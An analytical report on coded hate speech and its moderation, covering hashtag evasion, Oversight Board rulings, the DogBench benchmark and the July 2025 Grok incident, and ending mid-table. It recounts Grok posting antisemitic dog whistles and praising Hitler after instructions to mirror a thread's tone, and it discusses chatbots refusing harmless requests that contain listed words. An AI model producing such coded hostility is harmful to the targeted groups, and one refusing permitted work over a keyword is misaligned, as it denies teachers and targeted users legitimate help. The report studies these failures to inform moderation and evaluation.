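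The Institute's practical suggestion is to treat a sudden rise in an old forum term on mainstream platforms as a warning.

### Substitution after a ban

Codes can change much faster when a platform bans them. Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. In *Thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users switched to altered spellings of the moderated hashtags. The spellings grew more elaborate over time.

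These users had an easier task than the people who spread "goyslop", because they already wanted to find one another and knew what the old hashtag meant. They only had to agree on a new label for the same meaning, whereas "gammon" was an existing word whose meaning changed.

Users can also move to an ordinary hashtag. According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), communities adopt innocent terms because a platform can't block them without blocking innocent posts. In short videos, the code may be a sound or an image instead of a word, and something innocent can become associated with eating disorders after a cultural event. A ban can therefore turn a problem a keyword list could handle into one that depends on context.

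Moderation may still be worthwhile when users invent new spellings to evade it. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok. Users on all three expressed concerns and looked for support in similar ways, but weaker moderation, as on X, allowed toxic echo chambers that amplified pro-anorexia messages. The platforms differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that moderation caused the difference. But it suggests that counting new spellings is a poor way to judge a ban, since a community can invent many and still reach fewer people.

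### Spreading, labelling and retraining

Whether a classifier catches a code in time depends on how fast the code spreads, how fast people label examples of it and how often the developer retrains the model. The spread, the labeling and the wait between retrainings can each last anywhere from days to years.

The German newspaper's moderators checked every comment before publication, so new labels arrived every day. Research datasets are much less current. The newest tweets in Bokaei and colleagues' dataset were nearly four years old when it appeared in September 2026. Models can also be out of date. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, more than a year before Di Bonaventura and colleagues published their results in 2025.

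Justen and colleagues found that a classifier's performance can fall significantly in as little as four months. One remedy they mention is to retrain regularly on the newest posts and drop the oldest. Nearly all the remedies require people to label some new posts. To save labour, a platform could ask them to label only the posts the classifier is least certain about, but this could work badly for codes. A post with an unknown code may look so harmless that the classifier would be confident about it and never send it to a person.

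Suppose a platform takes two weeks to notice a new code and four weeks to label enough examples, and retrains its classifier every 13 weeks. If the labels are equally likely to be ready at any point in that cycle, the wait for the next retraining averages 6.5 weeks, bringing the average total delay to 12.5 weeks. For a code that stays in use for two years, the classifier misses the first 12% of its life on average. If users replace a hashtag every eight weeks, the update arrives after they have stopped using it about 85% of the time.

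| Time to label examples | Time between retrainings | Average total delay | Chance of an update within eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 12.5 weeks | 15% |
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 50% |
| 2 weeks | 13 weeks | 10.5 weeks | 31% |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 100% |

Even in the last row, the classifier has the right examples for only about two of the hashtag's eight weeks. Tools that discover new codes could shorten the two weeks before anyone notices, and a model that reads an updated policy could avoid the wait for retraining. Someone would still have to work out what the code means and who else uses the same word innocently.

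## Whose reading should count: platform rules, reviewers and appeals

A platform that knows what a code can mean still has to decide whose understanding of a post matters. It could go by what the author meant, what a reasonable viewer would take from the post, what the targeted group takes from it, or how it is likely to affect the people who actually see it. These standards usually lead to the same decision about open abuse, but often to different decisions about coded posts. The fullest public record of such disputes comes from the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but only has to respond to its policy recommendations.

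### Four standards for judging a coded post

Judging a post by its author's intention protects people who quote hatred to condemn it. In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells. The piece was about the unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Canada. Its title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quoted the thinking behind such schools, and Meta removed the post as hate speech. In its *Wampum belt* ruling, the Oversight Board inferred the artist's purpose from the artwork, the accompanying text and readers' comments, and found that Meta had been wrong to remove the post.

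Intention is a worse guide to jokes. Judging by intention could clear someone who posts "Hitler did nothing wrong" only to provoke, even if Jewish viewers feel threatened. Users also rarely explain what they meant. In the case behind the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025), the Board invited three users to explain their posts, and none did.

Under a reasonable-viewer standard, moderators don't have to guess at motives, and authors have a fair chance of predicting the result. Meta's published rules lean toward this standard, letting the company remove "ambiguous or implicit language" when context allows it to reasonably understand that a post breaks the rules. But reasonable people don't know most codes. If a neo-Nazi posts egg dumplings on an Austrian recipe page as a tribute to Hitler on his birthday, the post passes because a reasonable visitor sees only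 a dish. A platform can instead ask how a reasonable viewer from a particular community would read the post, but the result then depends heavily on which community it picks.

Members of the targeted group are more likely to recognise a coded insult. *CyberWell Policy Recommendations* (Cohen Montemayor, 2025), written for a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes rat and devil emojis that users posted under a Jewish influencer's family photo for the Jewish New Year. A passing viewer might think the replies silly, but the family would probably understand them at once. Members of the group can also be mistaken, however. A Jewish viewer may sincerely feel threatened by the "88" on a graduation sweatshirt, and removing the photo would punish the wearer for a coincidence.

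Targets also disagree with one another, as the annotators who judged slurs against their own communities did, and sometimes a phrase matters to more than one group. Users appealed when Meta left up posts that said "From the River to the Sea" in reference to Palestine, arguing that the phrase broke rules against hate speech, incitement or dangerous organisations (Global Freedom of Expression, *Posts That Include From the River to the Sea*, 2024). If Meta simply deferred to one group's reading, its choice of group would decide a political dispute.

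Finally, a platform could judge a post by its likely effect, which is closest to the reason for having rules. A code that reaches five researchers would then matter less than a milder one that reaches thousands of hostile followers. But a rule based only on effects would count against the congressman in the "inner city" experiment, even though he was defending food stamps. Platforms also have to predict these effects, usually without measurements of what similar posts have done.

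The standards can serve different purposes. Members of a targeted group can provide evidence about what a code means without having the final say on every post. The author's intention seems more relevant to penalising an account than to removing a post, and a post's likely effect can help moderators choose between removal and a milder measure. For the removal decision, the best starting point is probably how a reasonable viewer who knows the relevant local history would read the post, because a moderator can explain that judgement to the author.

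### The monkey-emoji decision

In February 2026 the Board ruled on two posts from May 2025. One, by a Facebook user in Brazil, was a dubbed scene from the film *The Hangover* in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Text over the video labelled the characters "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji.

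The other post was a comment on an Instagram video from Ireland. The video's creator condemned teenagers who had shouted a racist slur at a Black woman. The commenter rejected that message, hoped the situation would "blow up" and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with people represented by monkey emojis.

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* recounts what happened next:

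1. Meta's automated systems detected both posts as possible violations. The classifier then judged the Brazilian post harmless. It couldn't confidently identify the language of the Irish comment, which was English, so it took no action.
2. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta's systems did not prioritise the reports for human review.
3. Users appealed to Meta, and human reviewers left both posts up.
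4. Users appealed to the Board. After it selected the cases, Meta's specialists looked again, and the company removed both posts in July 2025.

A fault in Meta's tools had also prevented proper translation and sent the Brazilian post for initial assessment to someone who did not know Portuguese. Meta said it had fixed the fault. It attributed the reviewers' other mistakes to ambiguous context, incomplete review and misapplied guidance on visual signs such as emojis.

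Meta already knew about this code. Its internal guidance listed the monkey and banana emojis as possible comparisons between people and animals, and its public rules specifically mentioned comparing Black people to apes. Meta also instructed reviewers to consider the whole post and the surrounding comments. A better glossary would therefore have helped little in these two cases.

The Board found that both posts broke the rule and overturned Meta's original decisions to leave them up. The Irish comment was the easier case, since it appeared under a video about racism against a Black woman. The Brazilian author could have claimed to be joking about how rich clubs compete for young players, and Meta read the video partly as a comment on recruitment. But a viewer who follows football would associate the monkey with years of racist abuse of Black players, including Real Madrid's Vinícius Júnior.

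The Oversight Board also considered the likely effect and concluded that labels or warning screens would not give enough protection. This part of its reasoning is weaker. It wrote that the Brazilian video was inciting "likely and imminent" discrimination, but its evidence was about racism in football generally, not the people who watched this video. The reach of the Irish post is also unclear, because the decision lists just over 4,000 views in one place and more than 293,000 likes in another.

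A ban on the emoji would have been a mistake. Board researchers examined the 150 most engaged public posts containing it on Facebook and Instagram between October 2024 and October 2025. Most showed monkeys, memes or light-hearted pranks. When discussing Black people, some users used the emoji to compare them to animals, while others used it to describe or condemn racism. Users who appeared to be Black also applied it to themselves, sometimes as a joke, although the researchers couldn't verify who they were. Popular posts aren't a random sample, so they don't establish how common each use is, especially in comments.

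The Board made three new recommendations:

- Meta should audit the data that trains its hateful-conduct systems and regularly add examples of emoji use, including new hateful uses, in all languages.
- It should coordinate its existing measures against hateful campaigns so that they protect people whom the posts imply but don't name.
- It should monitor hateful emoji use before, during and just after major sporting events such as the 2026 World Cup.

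It also repeated an older recommendation that Meta prompt users to reconsider posts before publishing them. The training-data audit could help with the classifier's misjudgement of the Brazilian post, but it wouldn't necessarily help software recognise English or make an appeal reviewer read the whole post.

### What earlier cases reveal about the rules

Meta's reviewers had made similar mistakes before, in both directions:

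| Post | User reports | Human reviews that got it wrong | Meta's original decision | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knin cartoon | 397 | About 40 | Left up | Removed |
| Polish post about trans people | 12 | 3 | Left up | Removed |
| Wampum belt | 0 | 2 | Removed | Restored |

The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision concerned an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper* that a Croatian page posted in December 2021. In the video, a piper leads rats out of the city of Knin and into a tractor. It never mentions Serbs, but many Croatians and Serbs would recognise a reference to Operation Storm, a 1995 military operation in which Croatian forces retook the city and Serbs fled, some of them on tractors.

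All of the reviewers spoke Croatian, so a lack of language skills doesn't explain the result. If each had independently had even a 10% chance of calling the video a violation, the chance of all 40 missing it would have been only about 1.5%. A shared instruction is a more likely cause. Meta had told reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent, and they apparently read the policy as requiring an explicit comparison. Meta itself first decided that the video broke only the spirit of the policy, then that it also broke the letter.

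The Oversight Board asked Meta to state that its rules cover implicit references to a group when people would reasonably understand them. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon* lists this recommendation as "implementing in part".

The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people* concerns a post that paired a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with a pun encouraging suicide. Automated systems closed ten of the 12 reports, some because the post had low scores for severity and likely spread. Meta said the reviewers who left it up had applied its guidelines strictly. Under those guidelines, an attack on a flag alone was an attack on a concept, not on people. The user had written "I am a transphobe" in their profile, and the Board thought Meta could have used this when deciding what to send for review.

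The wampum belt case shows the opposite danger. One classifier had low confidence that the post was hateful, but another predicted it might spread widely, so Meta sent it to human review. Two reviewers in the Asia-Pacific region then called it hate speech. Internal guidance was to lean towards removal when the intent behind hateful words was unclear. A post's likely reach can be a good reason to check it quickly, but it is not evidence of whether the post is hateful.

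The Oversight Board's 2025 decision on symbols shows how much depends on what happens when reviewers are unsure. Under its policy on dangerous organisations, Meta removes references to hateful ideologies if the author's intention is ambiguous. It sorts associated symbols into three lists:

- **Notorious symbols that hate groups use heavily.** Reviewers treat these as violations in themselves.
- **Symbols that people mostly use in connection with such groups.** Reviewers remove these unless the context is acceptable, such as political discussion. This list includes the kolovrat, a swastika-like symbol that neo-Nazis and some pagans use.
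- **Symbols with common harmless uses.** Specialists judge these in context, although Meta removes them if the post has no caption or context. The Odal rune, which the Nazis appropriated from an old alphabet, is on this list.

The Board upheld the removal of a post that combined a kolovrat with the words "Slavic Army" and expressions of Slavic pride. A minority objected to treating Slavic pride as white nationalism. Members agreed that one post with the Odal rune should be removed and another left up. The first showed a woman wearing a swastika on an iron cross and a "Defend Europe" shirt with a rifle on it. The second showed drawings of the rune with a neutral account of its early history. Both posts contained the same rune, so the outcomes depended on what else was in each post.

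### Waiting for someone to report a post

Until January 2025, Meta's systems could find hateful posts and remove them automatically. They can still detect possible violations, but the company told the Oversight Board that it now removes hateful conduct in response to reports from users or alerts from organisations it calls Trusted Partners. It may still act without waiting for a report in countries in crisis and against particular high-risk trends. Its classifiers also prioritise explicit violations, partly because the meaning of emojis depends so much on context.

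This change should reduce wrongful removals. Nobody reported the wampum belt post, so a similar one would now have a better chance of staying up. But users can report a coded message only if they see it and recognise the code, and those who approve of it have no reason to report it. Codes that circulate among sympathisers, including those that help a group recruit, are therefore especially likely to escape removal. In the monkey-emoji cases, many people recognised and reported the abuse, but Meta still left it up.

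EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. Mistaken removals halved. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) adds that violating content remained about as rare as before in most problem areas. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, argues that these figures probably don't reflect what is happening on the platforms, because Meta also changed how it assesses and reports violations. The figures are particularly weak evidence about coded posts, because reviewers won't count a post as a violation if they don't recognise it as one.

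Meta has also added language models as a second opinion, mainly on content that other systems have flagged for removal. They took no part in the monkey-emoji cases. The effect of such a check is easy to see in the invented test of 1,000 posts from earlier. Suppose a language model reviews the classifier's flags and clears 30 of the harmless posts but also, by mistake, four harmful ones:

| | Classifier alone | With second opinion |
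|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 80 | 76 |
| Harmful posts missed | 20 | 24 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 15 |
| Precision | 64% | 84% |

The second opinion removes two-thirds of the wrongful flags. But the model never receives the 20 posts that the classifier missed, so even a very capable model can't catch a code in them. To find those posts, Meta would have to use a model earlier in the process or have it check a sample of unflagged posts.

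Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI enforcement over the next few years, focusing on severe violations such as scams and illegal content. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would rely less on outside moderation firms. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

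The Oversight Board opened an inquiry on October 1, 2026, with its announcement *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system and plans to publish guidance for the whole industry. The announcement asks for comments on how language models compare with existing classifiers and reviewers, when cases should go to a person, how appeals should work and how outsiders could audit the system. It reports no findings. CyberWell (2026) replied that harmful meaning can depend on how several parts of a post combine and that the models also need to work on comments, usernames and audio.

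### Are rules on implied meaning too vague?

People can avoid a banned word more easily than they can avoid every meaning a stranger might infer. Rules on implied meaning therefore give moderators a lot of discretion, and a moderator who dislikes a speaker's politics could find a code in almost anything. Honest mistakes also tend to fall on people whose speech the moderator doesn't understand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has long criticised Meta for wrongly removing content because of poor knowledge of languages and cultures. In January 2025 it welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and cited reports that some of them had censored LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025).

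The decision on symbols supports this objection. Meta doesn't publish its lists, partly because it thinks people would use them to get around enforcement. Its internal definition of a prohibited "reference" was broader than the public one, and it had never systematically audited two of the three lists. Board members disagreed about the Slavic Army post even with outside research and months to consider it, so a moderator with a queue of posts is unlikely to be more consistent.

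The Board's reply relies on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that limits how states may restrict speech. Meta has committed itself to respecting it. A restriction has to pass three tests:

- **Legality.** The rule must be public and clear enough for people to follow, and must not give enforcers unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim.** It must serve a recognised purpose, such as protecting other people's rights.
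- **Necessity and proportionality.** It must be suited to that purpose, use the least intrusive means that would work, and not restrict speech more than the purpose justifies.

These tests can separate better rules on implied meaning from worse ones. The ban on comparing Black people to apes is specific, so the Board considered it clear enough to cover an emoji making the same comparison. It found the guidance in the Knin case unclear, and it told Meta to publish its definition of "references" and explain how it compiles its lists of symbols. Under proportionality, a moderator also has options besides removal. The minority in the Slavic Army case noted that Meta could have stopped recommending the post, which had fewer than 100 views.

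The reply is less convincing on how much harm should justify removal. In the Knin case, the Oversight Board acknowledged that the treaty's rule on incitement requires imminent harm, and it did not expect the cartoon to cause any. It approved the removal anyway, reasoning that a company may set a lower threshold than a state because a company doesn't impose criminal or civil penalties. That difference is important, but it means users get less protection than the reference to human-rights law might suggest.

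They may also have little legal recourse in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that platforms' core moderation decisions are protected expression. Legal Theory Blog's *Aswad & Carozza on Global Free Expression Standards for Content Moderation* (2026) introduces an article by two of the Board's co-chairs on using international standards to govern moderation instead. Such standards depend heavily on companies' willingness to follow them, at least where no law requires it.

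Clearer rules would answer only part of the objection, because somebody still has to apply them to a particular post. Appeals can correct mistakes, but in the wampum belt, Knin, Polish and monkey-emoji cases, Meta changed its decision only after the Board took an interest. Meta couldn't explain why two reviewers made the same error in the wampum belt case, because moderators didn't record their reasons. A short written reason, such as "the monkey stands for Brazilian players", would give the post's author something specific to dispute and the next reviewer something to check. Language models could write a reason for every decision, but the tests on dog whistles and memes showed that a model can reach the right verdict and still give the wrong reason.

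## How chatbots respond to coded requests and produce coded content

A reviewer judging the Irish monkey-emoji comment could look at the video above it and the rest of the conversation. A chatbot has only the user's words, any earlier conversation and its operator's instructions. It would also be writing the potentially harmful text itself. The user might keep the reply private or post it to 10,000 people, so every audience figure in the earlier harm formula would be a guess.

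### Four requests about one code

Suppose four people send a chatbot requests involving the word "cosmopolitan":

| Request | What the chatbot would write | Where the reply might go |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what the word means in far-right posts | A description of the code | Mostly to the person who asked |
| Label 50 comments that contain it | Verdicts on other people's text | A moderation queue |
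| Write a speech for a novel's antisemitic villain | New coded hostility, within a story | A book, or a post without the book around it |
| Write a slogan with it | Either a harmless slogan or new coded hostility | Posters and posts for a mixed audience |

Explaining the code is the easiest to justify, because AJC already publishes the code's history and an answer would give an antisemite almost nothing new. Helping the moderator is nearly as easy to justify, because the comments already exist and the main risk is mislabeling them.

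When a novelist asks a chatbot for a convincing villain, the chatbot has to write some coded hostility. The harm depends largely on whether the villain's speech is used outside the book. A speech that refers to the plot, or that another character answers, is harder to reuse as propaganda than a freestanding monologue.

A slogan is short and easy to repeat, and it has no surrounding text to clarify its meaning. But the user may own a cocktail bar and mean the drink, so the chatbot could ask what the slogan is for or write one that is plainly about drinks. The case for declining is much stronger if the user wants a campaign slogan against "the cosmopolitan elite", although Hawley's defenders would say the phrase is only an attack on rich people.

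### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule headings of the February 2025 version. One rule was to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups. Another was to comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content, which would cover translating or classifying user-supplied text. The moderator's request fits the second rule well. The slogan falls under the first only if coded hostility counts as hateful content, which is unclear from the heading.

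OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

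Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, so the approach to hateful content has probably not changed much. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Coded requests are often difficult cases because their answers aren't obvious.

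Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement and less on rules for particular topics. Because Claude, Anthropic's model, usually can't verify who is asking, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Anthropic also warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence and against refusing to engage with fiction.

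A simple formula, which is not Anthropic's, shows how this exercise might work. Let $p$ be the share of people sending a request who would misuse the answer, $b$ the benefit of answering each of the others, and $h$ the harm from each misuse. Answering does more good than harm when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If the benefit is 1 in each case and misusing the explanation does a harm of 0.5, the chatbot should explain the code unless more than two-thirds of the people asking would misuse it. If misusing a slogan does a harm of 9, the chatbot should write it only if fewer than 10% would misuse it. The threshold for flagging posts is calculated the same way. Nobody has measured these quantities for coded requests, and the formula leaves out the option of asking the user a question first, which is often the best choice.

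Both companies' documents leave a lot to the model's judgement when a request has two plausible meanings. They also describe how the developer wants the model to behave, which may differ from how it does behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tests whether models follow such documents. Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so a company can't assume that every Anthropic model it buys will follow it in full.

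### DogBench

*Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what models write when a prompt contains a dog whistle. Its benchmark, DogBench, has 50 templates that ask for things like speeches, editorials, jokes and short stories. Some templates ask the model to support whatever the term stands for, some ask it to oppose it, and others take no side. Filling them with 223 terms from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary produced 11,150 prompts. For comparison, the researchers put openly offensive terms into the same templates for another 5,900 prompts.

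Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged replies from eight open models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, it rated 16.70% of replies to the dog-whistle prompts as harmful, compared with 3.83% of replies to the explicit ones. The published percentages fit about 36 dog whistles per template, or roughly 1,800 prompts per model, so each model apparently answered only a sample of the prompts.

The average harm rates by type of prompt were:

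| Type of prompt | Dog whistles | Explicit terms |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 17.80% | 2.37% |
| Opinion | 11.75% | 0.90% |
| Humour | 21.54% | 9.62% |
| Story | 14.72% | 1.95% |

Humour had the highest average with both kinds of term. Liu and colleagues suggest that models wrongly treat hostile jokes as acceptable creative writing. But with dog whistles, three of the ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini, did worse on role play than on humour.

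Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family. The harm rate on dog whistles was 16.78% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 19.75% for the 70-billion version. For Qwen2.5 it was 15.09% at 32 billion parameters and 15.99% at 72 billion, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues think larger models may be better at recovering the hidden meaning and then write text that fits it, but two pairs of models are too few to establish this.

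One template was a request to explain a term's implicit meaning, much like the first request about "cosmopolitan". Depending on the model, 0% to 5.6% of replies to it were harmful, or at most two of about 36. The other tasks drew harmful replies much more often on average.

### Does the fourfold gap hold up?

The gap between 16.70% and 3.83% is hard to interpret because the judge applied a different standard to each kind of prompt. For dog whistles, the judge received the term's hidden meaning and could mark a reply as implicitly or explicitly harmful. For explicit terms, it received no hidden meaning and had only one harm category, intended for explicit harm. A mildly hostile joke could therefore count as harmful in reply to a dog whistle but not in reply to an explicit term.

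The smaller Llama model's results depend on whether implicit harm is counted. Its replies were harmful for 16.78% of dog-whistle prompts and 5.80% of prompts with explicit terms. But only 0.33% of its replies to dog-whistle prompts were explicitly harmful, and nearly all the other harmful replies contained only implicit harm. Counting only explicit harm for dog whistles would reverse the result, with explicit terms producing more harmful replies. That comparison wouldn't be fair either, because the judge's instructions for explicit terms also covered replies that merely justify or normalise harmful attitudes.

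The list also inherits the glossary's problem with terms that are common in innocent use, such as "school choice", "public school" and "food stamps". A model asked for an editorial supporting school choice would probably write the usual arguments for letting parents pick a school. A judge told that the phrase can carry a racial message might mark the same editorial as implicitly harmful. The harm rate was 21.25% for prompts that asked for support and 13.50% for prompts that asked for opposition, and some of that difference may come from ordinary political arguments. With other terms, support may be the harmless side, since an editorial *against* food stamps seems more likely to carry a coded message than one in favour.

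The researchers' checks don't resolve these problems. People agreed with the judge's scores on 92.6% of a sample of 500 replies, which is evidence that the judge applied its instructions sensibly but not that the two sets of instructions are equivalent. The researchers also reran the small Llama model with its randomness turned off and again found a gap. However, the rerun's four figures for explicit terms are identical to the 70-billion-parameter model's figures in the main test, which looks like a copying error.

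A fairer test would give the judge the same scale and background information for coded and openly hostile terms, and would report results for each term separately. It would probably still find some real failures, because the list also includes phrases with hardly any innocent use, such as "Zionist Occupation Government". DogBench is decent evidence that models sometimes write coded hostility on request, but it only weakly supports the claim that they do so four times as often as they write open hostility.

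The tested models are also no longer current. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), and GPT-4.1 is several generations older. It isn't clear whether the rates would have risen or fallen since then, because a model that knows more codes is better equipped both to refuse to write a hostile slogan and to write an effective one.

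### Grok and "every damn time"

On July 8, 2025, Grok, a widely used chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a dog whistle on the social network X. Grok replies to users publicly there, so its answers reach a mixed audience. A user had asked it to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok named someone with the surname Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and added "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." It also tagged an X account that appeared to have nothing to do with the woman, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

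The phrase looks innocuous to most people. A Gizmodo article quoted by Gruber (2025) explains that Nazis on X post it in reply to Jewish surnames to claim that Jews are behind every bad event. DogBench lists a close variant.

When users asked Grok what the phrase meant, it called it a nod to a "pattern-noticing meme" about Jewish surnames and left-wing activism, CBS News reported. Grok could explain the code it had used, so better knowledge of dog whistles would not have prevented the reply. Its other replies that day were openly antisemitic. It called itself "MechaHitler" and named Hitler when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people.

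xAI first said that it was removing the posts and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", a statement carried by Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). A filter of that kind would probably catch praise of Hitler more easily than three ordinary words about a surname.

The company later apologised and blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update had brought back a set of deprecated instructions, according to the statement quoted by The Post Millennial. xAI said that they were active for 16 hours and that the underlying language model was not the cause. It experimented with the instructions and identified three lines as responsible, which Willison (2025) reproduces:

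- One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok prioritize matching the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing. NPR's report focused on a different instruction, added the previous weekend, not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on the day of the posts but did not include it among the three lines it later blamed.

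xAI's explanation is plausible, and it fits the way Grok became more extreme as users goaded it. But it comes from the company's own investigation, and it identifies what triggered the behaviour rather than where Grok learned the phrase. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such content was unsurprising from models first trained on unfiltered online data. Axios also noted an observation by Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council that Grok had already used "every damn time" hundreds of times. If those earlier uses were antisemitic too, the July 7 update can't be the whole cause.

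The episode also suggests that more context does not always make a chatbot safer. Grok had access to the thread, and its instructions were to imitate the thread's tone. Under OpenAI's rule, models should instead use context to work out what a person wants, but a model that does this well could also become better at telling hostile users what they want to hear.

Outside context caused another problem a week later. xAI said that when users asked its newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme from jokes and posts about the first failure (Willison, 2025).

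### Refusing because of a word

A developer could avoid some of these failures by having the chatbot refuse any request that contains a known code, but it would then refuse harmless requests too. DogBench's list includes "shoah", the Hebrew name for the Holocaust, so a teacher who asked for help with a lesson on the Shoah would get a refusal, as would a parent with a question about a public school.

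DogBench can't detect wrongful refusals, because it counts every refusal as safe. A model that refused everything would get a harm rate of 0%. The small Llama model refused about 24% of the dog-whistle prompts, including 39% of the role-play ones. Many of those refusals were probably right, since several role-play templates ask for promotional messages or speeches in support of a term. But four of the 14 role-play templates ask for text that opposes the term, such as a speech or an editorial. A model that reacts only to the term would also refuse to help people argue against the idea behind it. The published refusal rates aren't broken down by stance or term, so readers can't use them to count the wrongful refusals.

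The evidence is more direct for moderators. The refusals and blocked answers in Kruk and colleagues' tests were responses to essentially the second of the four "cosmopolitan" requests.

The clearest evidence that chatbot safeguards may block targeted groups comes from the guard model WildGuard, which flagged every post with a reclaimed term in Chance and Chang's test. The test used social media posts, but a service that blocked prompts with WildGuard would probably also reject a gay user's request for help editing such a post. The evidence about teachers is less direct. WildGuard also flags many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and lessons about hate speech contain many dangerous-sounding phrases.

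A better benchmark than DogBench would pair each term with one request that a model should answer and one that it should refuse, and count both kinds of error. A model that refused every prompt containing "Shoah" would get half of those prompts wrong, whereas DogBench would give it a perfect score on them.

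## Ways to give classifiers context, and what each costs

A chatbot that refuses every prompt containing "Shoah" reacts to the word, even when the rest of the conversation shows that the user is a teacher. Developers can give a model more context, such as the surrounding thread, account information, a written policy or a glossary. They can also pass the decision to a person who understands the coded language.

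People judge a request's safety differently when they know its context. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) added descriptions of the setting to problematic requests and found that these significantly affected people's judgements (p < 0.0001). Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists 450 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 annotators for each combination. Seven models' verdicts matched the annotators' majority verdict 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. Commercial models differed from people's judgements most noticeably in the safe contexts, so they were probably refusing requests that people considered acceptable.

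These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the requests looked harmful, unlike most coded requests. The test also presented the context as fact, but a real chatbot often has only the user's word for it.

### The thread and the community

The Irish monkey-emoji comment was much easier to understand under a video about racism than on its own. Researchers disagree about how often a thread makes such a difference. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), showing annotators the previous comment and the discussion title changed the toxicity labels of only 5.2% of comments in one dataset. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), Yu, Blanco and Hong found that showing annotators the preceding comment changed their judgements of most Reddit comments. The tasks probably explain much of the gap. Yu and colleagues' annotators had to separate hate from counter speech, which is hard to recognise without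 seeing the comment it answers.

Context can also show that a post isn't abusive. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes a 2021 study in which Menini and colleagues had annotators relabel a dataset with the conversation in view. The share of posts labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. But a classifier performed worse when Menini's team gave it the same context.

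Classifiers often have trouble using the thread around a post. *Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) also found this with 153,144 Twitter replies. BERT had an F1 of 0.70 both with the reply alone and with the parent tweet's text added, while three simpler models got worse with the added text. BERT reached 0.82 only after the researchers added measurements of the two tweets, such as sentiment scores and counts of abusive words. The labels came from Perspective API, so these scores measure agreement with Perspective, which may itself have ignored the thread.

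A platform could also tell the model which community a post appears in. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested this with 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, asking models to predict which ones members had upvoted heavily. The table gives AUC:

| | Comment only | With community description | With description and parent comment |
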